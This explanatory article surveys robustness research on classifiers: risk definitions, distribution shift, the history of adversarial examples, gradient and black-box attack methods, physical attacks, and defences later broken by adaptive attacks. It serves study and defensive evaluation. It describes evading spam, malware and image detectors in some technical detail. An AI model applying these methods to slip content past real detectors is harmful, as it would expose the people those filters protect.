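# Robustness research in machine learning: adversarial examples and distribution shift

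## What robustness means and how it is measured

Robustness in machine learning is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Researchers have mostly studied two causes of failure, adversarial examples and distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In an image, the alteration can be too small to see. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later receives. It can happen without an attacker, as when a hospital replaces the scanner that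 produced the training images.

Separate research communities developed around adversarial examples and distribution shift, each with its own benchmarks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on all kinds of attacks on machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Both communities start from the standard method for training and testing a classifier, but drop its assumption that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

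### Training and the held-out test

Training uses labelled examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct class. The standard theory assumes that these examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution P. A neural network f is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. It outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad that output is, given the correct class. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%.

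The developer wants a low average loss over everything P can produce. This average is the risk:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the average loss over the data distribution P, because nobody has all of P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The gradient shows which way to adjust them by giving, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also works on the pixels of an input while the parameters stay fixed, and many attacks consist of little more than that.

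A network can reach a low training loss by memorising, so developers hold back some examples as a test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the expected loss of a predictor on a fresh sample equals its risk, provided the predictor was fixed in advance. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly is therefore an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on P, and the error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, calculates that it takes roughly 10,000 test examples to be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, or 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on the normal approximation. The estimate becomes less trustworthy once people choose between models by their scores on the same test set.

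All of this depends on the test examples coming from P. A test set split off from the training data shares any oddities in that data, so they can't be detected from the test score. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, by using differences in age, hormone levels or diet. Its accuracy would not have been evidence of how well it worked on the patients the company hoped to serve.

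### Two ways of dropping the assumption

Suppose first that an opponent may alter each input before the model receives it. Write δ for the alteration, or perturbation, and ε for the largest size allowed, the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the quantity that most later work uses, the worst-case risk:

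$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

The examples still come from P, but each one now contributes the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. The attacker tries to find this maximum, while the defender looks for parameters that keep its average over P small. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

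Suppose instead that nobody tampers with anything and the inputs simply come from a different distribution Q. Then the quantity of interest is the ordinary risk with Q in place of P:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

These look like different problems. Both, however, are cases of one formula, the worst risk over a set U of distributions:

$$\sup_{Q\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

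If U contains only P, this is the ordinary risk. If U contains only one other distribution Q, it is the risk under that shift. If U contains every distribution made from P by moving each input at most ε without changing its label, it is the worst-case risk. This last set is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the longest single move needed to turn one distribution into another.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Every distribution in the ball can be obtained from P by moving inputs by at most ε. No such move can raise the loss on an example above the attacker's maximum, so the risk on that distribution cannot exceed the worst-case risk. Moving every input of P to where the attacker would put it gives a distribution that is also in the ball, and its ordinary risk equals the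 worst-case risk. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the same equality for labelled examples. The word "risk" needs some care here because published definitions of adversarial risk differ in small ways and not all of them are mathematically rigorous, as Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

What robustness means depends mostly on the choice of U. U cannot include every distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which the photographs stay the same but all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped, and no training method can prepare a model for that. In adversarial research, U contains all the distributions very close to P. In research on distribution shift, it usually contains one or a few that are much further from P, so a model that does well on one kind of set may not do well on the other.

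*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses adversarial risk to bound the risk under distribution shift. Risk here is the probability that the model fails, and the adversarial risk on P is the probability that it fails somewhere within distance R of an input drawn from P. If P can be turned into Q by moving inputs an average distance of at most μ, the risk on Q is at most the adversarial risk on P plus μ/R, because at most a fraction μ/R of the inputs can have moved further than R. When μ is a tenth of R, the risk on Q is at most ten percentage points above the adversarial risk on P. When μ is larger than R, the added term exceeds 100% and the bound gives no information. This is probably the case for most natural shifts in images, because the values of R in common use are small.

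### Budgets and threat models

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. If an image has three grey pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a perturbation changes them to 103, 146 and 200, the differences are 3, −4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. Raising all three original values by 4 instead would give the same ℓ∞ norm but a larger ℓ2 norm, about 6.9.

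The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Every colour value may therefore shift by up to eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, set this budget along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true label.

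Results under one norm cannot be converted into results under the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the model, and what counts as success. Success may mean any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For example, someone hiding a malicious program only needs the detector to classify it as harmless. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace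 the whole picture.

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The white-box case is standard in research, although few real attackers know that much. Security engineers have long assumed that a system's design will leak, and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold.

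Carlini and colleagues concede that small norm-bounded changes poorly represent what real attackers do, but argue that testing with them is still useful, because a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under broader ones. A good result is only a first step toward showing broader robustness.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes, and they have no counterpart to ε. Consider a classifier that learned to recognise bacterial pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays.

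In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, if a diagnostic classifier moves to a hospital with older patients, the images will look different on average, but any given image will still warrant the same diagnosis.

In label shift, the frequency of the classes, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how diseased lungs look. The shift still changes the best reading of an ambiguous image. If a certain shadow appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others, a patient with the shadow has a 30% chance of pneumonia when 5% of all patients have it, and a 77% chance when 30% do.

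In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer for them changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The type of shift determines what a developer can repair. Under covariate shift, the developer can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. This requires only unlabelled images from the new hospital, but it fails for any type of image absent from the training data. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the new class frequencies from the model's predictions and its known pattern of errors. Concept shift usually requires new labels. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks the difficulty of these shifts in the same way.

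Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men and then deployed on ordinary clinical scanners with a different age mix. Both the patients and the scanner change, and the model may even learn to predict cancer from image quality. The paper classifies a change of scanner separately, as acquisition shift, because the anatomy stays the same and only its measurement differs.

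### Why attacks can only overstate robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every allowed change. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3780 versions of the image. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer.

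Random sampling can measure a system's average performance, but it is not much help in finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An opponent who searches for that failure may find it immediately.

Researchers therefore run attacks, which search for a harmful perturbation within the budget. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image. If the attack fails, the score counts the image as robust, even though the attack may have missed a harmful perturbation. Measured robust accuracy on a given test set is therefore always at least as high as the true figure. A stronger attack lowers the score and brings it closer to the true figure but takes more computing time, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025)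 explains.

Combining attacks helps for the same reason. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard first test. An image counts as misclassified if any one of the four succeeds. Mathematical proofs that no allowed change can alter a prediction err in the opposite direction, giving a lower bound on robust accuracy that is often far below the true value.

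### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Under a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it still labels 600 of the 1,000 correctly. On 1,000 images from a new camera, it labels 780 correctly.

Clean accuracy is 95%, plus or minus about 1.4 points because of the sample size. This estimate is sound only for new images from the original source.

Robust accuracy is at most 60% on this test set of 1,000 images. If another attack breaks 100 of the surviving images, the figure drops to 50% although the classifier has not changed. If a proof covers 450 images, the true value is between 45% and 60%. The figure also counts mistakes made without any attack, which account for 50 of the 400 failures. Among the 950 images that the classifier had right, the attack succeeded on 350, or 37%. A worse classifier that starts with 700 right and keeps 600 has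 the same robust accuracy but an attack success rate of only 14%. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the two measures add up to 100% only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, so readers have to check which one a paper reports. Robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 also does not establish how the classifier will perform at 16/255, on rotated images or with a sticker on the lens.

Accuracy on the new camera is 78%, give or take 2.6 points. Unlike the 60%, this estimate did not involve a search for the worst case, so it could be too high or too low. The drop of 17 points is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The new camera may blur the picture, its owner may photograph harder subjects, or the labellers may have followed different rules. Photographing the same scenes with both cameras would help to separate these explanations. Accuracy on a third camera could be higher or much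 lower.

The 78% could have been lower than the 60%, because the attacker in this example had to stay within eight brightness steps of the original image, while the changes caused by a new camera have no such limit.

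## How adversarial examples were found and made

The first systematic studies of how to evade a trained classifier dealt with spam email. A typical statistical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail. It added up the weights in a message and blocked it if the total passed a threshold. Spammers soon learned to misspell words typical of spam and add words typical of legitimate mail. In the keynote *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) gives an example with a threshold of zero. A stock tip that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!" scores +6, because "start" counts +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" count +1 each. Writing "St4rt" and "b4ng" removes three points. Adding the word "campus", with a weight of −4, brings the total to −1, so the message gets through, and a person can still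 read it easily.

At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could work out which words to add to a message to get it past a particular filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, report that random dictionary words had failed in his tests, and that finding effective words took too much effort to be worthwhile against a single user. They tried the easier method of adding common English words to a short spam message, generating 1,000 random variants for each number of added words. The filter SpamBayes classified none of the variants with 100 dictionary words as legitimate, though it was unsure about 978. With 100 common words, it classified 943 as legitimate. Adding the original spam to its training data only lowered that to 735. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds.

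Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a mathematical game. The spammer loses something with each change to a message, for instance because the advertisement becomes less persuasive. The spammer looks for the set of changes that pushes the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than that loss. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the classifier.

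### From word lists to gradients

An attacker can see from a linear filter's weights which words to change. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each word, and for a while this seemed to protect it. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could devise. The strategy succeeded half the time against a linear version of the detector, but on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear one. They attributed the difference to the nonlinearity.

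This explanation was refuted within the year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which appeared at a conference in 2013 and online in 2017, Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. Near any given input, this gradient serves the same purpose as the missing weights. The attack follows the gradient to lower the score, towards "legitimate", until the total change to the input reaches a limit. For PDF files, the researchers let the attack add keywords but not remove any, so that the malicious file would keep working. The attack fooled both nonlinear support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks.

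The attacker did not need the real detector. Biggio's slides describe attackers training a surrogate, or stand-in classifier, on 100 files of their own, while the target had 500. Biggio and Roli (2017), in a survey also called *Wild Patterns*, report that attacks computed on a surrogate worked on the target with high probability. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their earlier figure of 0.025% was correct for an attack suited to linear classifiers, but it did not show how the detector would perform against an attack designed for it.

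Many accounts nevertheless begin with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), which reached a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli call 2014 the wrong start date, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still describe the 2014 date as a widespread misconception. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation in neural networks, although the 2013 evasion attacks had already fooled small networks. The misdating is understandable because, after a deep network won the main image-recognition competition in 2012, far more people were following deep learning than spam filtering. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned and expected that changing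 its answer would require visible changes to the object or its background.

### Imperceptible changes to photographs

Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all m pixel values in the valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimised c|r| plus the loss for class l. A higher c penalises large changes more heavily, and if it is too high, the image stays in its own class. They searched for a value of c at which the image just landed in class l, running a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS for each value they tried.

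They tested small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, along with AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The search succeeded on every image they tried. For photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of its 255 steps, changed the label to "ostrich". Random noise was far less harmful. On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while digits made hardly readable by random noise some fifteen times as strong were still classified correctly about half the time.

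More surprisingly, examples made for one network could fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. Test digits altered just enough to fool one network caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the alterations from an average of 0.062 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size produced 2.7%. The same enlargement raised the error rate from 26% to 98% in a network of a different design trained on the same half as the first.

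The smallest change that fools one network moves an image barely across that network's boundary between classes, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. Partly for this reason, Biggio and Roli argue that minimal changes are a poor test of security. Such changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who could make larger changes would do so to make the error as reliable as possible. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing perturbation budget, since testing at a single budget can miss a sharp drop in accuracy just beyond it.

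### One step along the gradient

The L-BFGS attack was slow, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster one that treats the network as if it were linear.

A linear model scores an input x as w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no input value may change by more than ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight, so δ = ε sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n input values with an average absolute weight of m.

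A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the average weight size is 0.1 and each value changes by 8/255, with signs chosen to move the score in one direction, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If the signs are random, each value still changes by 8/255, but most of the contributions cancel. The typical change in the score then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and for weights of equal size it is √3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.17. If the score is the log-odds that the image shows a cat and the model starts out 99% confident, random signs leave it at roughly 99%, while signs chosen to lower the score take it below 1%.

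A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss supplies a local substitute. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation per image. For a linear classifier of the digits 3 and 7, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation of size ε, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a more complex network classifying all ten digits, the same ε produced 89.4% errors, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change of 0.25 per pixel would be very large in a colour photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

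A network is only approximately linear, however, and the approximation gets worse further from the original image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, so a sixteenfold increase in budget barely changed the error rate. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so an ideal attack would not run out of options. The likelier reason for the plateau is that one large step often misses the perturbations that would fool the network.

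### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient at each step. Biggio and colleagues used an attack of this kind in 2013. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced a version for deep image classifiers, and Mądry and colleagues added a random start. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
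2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid brightness range to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often from several random starts, and count the image as broken if any attempt succeeds.

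Steps 2 to 4 in one line are

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection, the correction in step 4. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The attack may start at 103 and move to 105 and 107. The next step would reach 109, so the projection puts the pixel back at 108. If the gradient changes sign there because other pixels have moved in the meantime, the pixel goes back down to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have sent it straight to 108 or 92 and stopped.

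Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had ordinary training and a clean accuracy of 95.2%. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 32.7% under the fast gradient sign method and 3.5% under PGD. Testing with only the fast gradient sign method would therefore have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 29 percentage points.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem of finding the smallest change. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a size term plus a penalty for not reaching the target class t, but they chose the penalty differently. In the ℓ2 version the attacker minimises

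$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Z holds the network's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities. If the target's score is 2 and the highest score among the other classes is 7, the expression inside the outer maximum is 5, and the attack tries to reduce it. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero once the two scores are equal, and the attack then only tries to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 3, the attack keeps going until the target leads by three points, which requires a larger perturbation but makes the example more likely to transfer to other models.

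Using raw scores avoids a vanishing gradient when a network is extremely confident. The computed probabilities then round to exactly 0 or 1, and a gradient that passes through them can vanish even though the raw scores still change with the input. Carlini and Wagner also wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser could adjust v freely. They searched for a suitable c separately for each image. Their attacks often found smaller perturbations than earlier methods, and they also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to stop nearly all attacks. PGD tests whether a model fails within a given perturbation budget, while the Carlini–Wagner attack estimates how large a perturbation is needed to make it fail.

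### Attacks without access to the model

All these methods need gradients, which a company selling predictions over the internet doesn't provide. An attacker can instead use transfer, which means training a surrogate model, computing adversarial examples on it and sending them to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the target can supply the labels for the surrogate's training data. They began with a few handwritten digits, asked an online classifier to label them and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then generated new digits by changing the old ones in directions to which the surrogate was sensitive, and repeated the cycle. The online classifier misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples computed on the surrogate.

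The other way is to query the target while building each example. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the scores. This estimates one component of the gradient with two queries. A full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries, so practical attacks estimate only some components or test random directions. If the target returns only a class, the attacker can use a method such as the boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017). It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, rejecting any step that would make the answer correct. Query attacks also help test defences, because they still work where a model's gradients are useless. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack is a query attack.

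The term "black-box" exaggerates how little these attackers know. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker must at least know what kind of features the system uses. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program will not hide it from a detector that only watches what programs do.

### Printed photographs, stop signs and a turtle

An attacker who alters a digital image controls each pixel exactly, but a printed or painted pattern has to survive the printer, the camera and changes in angle, distance and light. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial ImageNet photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the results through Inception v3, an image classifier they had full access to. When they used the fast gradient sign method and changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps, the classifier's first choice was wrong for about two-thirds of the photographs.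 Iterative attacks were stronger on the original files, but printing and photographing undid them more often because their finer patterns were easier to destroy.

Those prints lay flat in front of the camera. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from varying distances and angles, and the network classified most of the pictures correctly. They suggested that such attacks would fail against a moving car.

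Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, raised the average probability of the wrong class over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and camera errors, rather than its probability for a single picture. They used this method to design the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, Inception v3 labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was classified as one in 59% of its photographs.

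Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every picture from a stationary test and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers were visible but could pass for graffiti. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, had full knowledge of its workings and gave it images cropped to the sign. A car's full system must first find the sign, and can combine many frames with maps and other sensors. The experiment showed that a physical attack can work at different distances and from a moving car, but it did not measure the danger to cars on the road.

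### Whether real attackers need tiny changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over instead of computing adversarial stickers. They reviewed the security scenarios that researchers had used to justify their work and found hardly any in which an attacker was limited to imperceptible changes to a given image. A spammer can write a new message, and someone uploading forbidden pictures can crop them, rotate them or try different ones until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers either to study what real attackers can do or to stop presenting tiny perturbations as a security problem.

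The history of malware detection supports them. Biggio's keynote describes attacks that fooled a neural detector of malicious Windows programs by adding a few padding bytes, and others that evaded some commercial products by inserting sections copied from harmless programs. The altered programs still had to run, but the changes didn't have to escape human notice.

The usual reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that the small ball of perturbations around an image is a necessary first test. This is sound if the real attacker can do everything the test allows. A person who may upload any picture can upload one that differs from the original by 8/255, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against that person. The argument is weaker for attackers with different limits. Someone with a handful of stickers can't adjust every pixel of a camera image, and someone who can only add bytes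 to a program can't make small changes to the existing ones. A model might fail the test and still be safe from these attackers, or pass it and be easy for them to fool.

The small ball does offer a precise question that different laboratories can check. Biggio calls such tests toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, and contrasts them with attacks on language models, which are more realistic but lack an agreed definition of security. He sees only small progress even on the toy problems after more than twenty years, which he says is because defences are hard to evaluate reliably.

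## Defences that failed when retested

Researchers who design a defence usually also run the attacks that test it, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. From 2016 onwards, a handful of researchers retested published defences for image classifiers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

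### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described an early defence that seemed to work extremely well in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's class probabilities instead of the bare labels. During training, both networks divided their raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Removing that division afterwards left the second network with very large scores. On one network, the attack success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. The researchers attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10^30.

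Gradients can shrink almost to zero without the network becoming any more robust. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 7 and the only other class a score of 2. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.007, which is also roughly the size of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores. Multiplying every score by 20 widens the gap between the classes from 5 to 100 and shrinks both the probability and the gradient to about 4 × 10^−44, which a computer will usually treat as zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow. But the multiplication doesn't change which class scores highest for any image, so every adversarial example for the old network also fools the new one. An attacker can find these examples by dividing the scores by 20 before computing the gradient.

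In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by reducing the network's scores before they were converted to probabilities and making two other minor changes. The modified attack got a distilled network to assign 96.4% of handwritten digits to a class the attacker chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

In gradient masking, the model has no gradient that an attacker can use, but harmful perturbations still exist. This misleads designers because most standard attacks rely on gradients, and a failed attack looks the same whether the gradient was useless or no harmful perturbation existed.

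### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers. It considered attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew its method but not its trained parameters.

Several detectors failed even against attackers who were unaware of them. One took its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the examples made with their stronger attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

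Another defence added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It detected 98.5% of Carlini–Wagner examples computed on the original, undefended network. When the attack was run on the defended network instead, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A similar attack works when the detector is a separate network. The attacker combines the two networks into one function with eleven outputs, in which the eleventh is highest whenever the detector flags the input, and then runs an ordinary attack that targets one of the other ten.

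These are adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. They can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. One detector ran the classifier many times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack combined the classifier and detector as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that the detector's output varied too widely in size for the optimisation to work. They then searched for images that fooled several versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a partly successful defence. The detector was still the best of the ten, increasing the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold,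 though people still could not see the changes.

One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits that turned out to come from the edges of the images. MNIST images have a border that is almost always pure black, and attacks usually brightened it slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### The defences of 2018

Designers then began to test against iterative attacks such as PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Of those seven, Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen.

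Some of these defences included a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues devised an attack, backward pass differentiable approximation, that runs the real encoding to get the network's output but replaces the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration but accurate enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

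The same method works on defences that clean an image before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, g(x) is usually close to x, so the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classification, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use against the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many such choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

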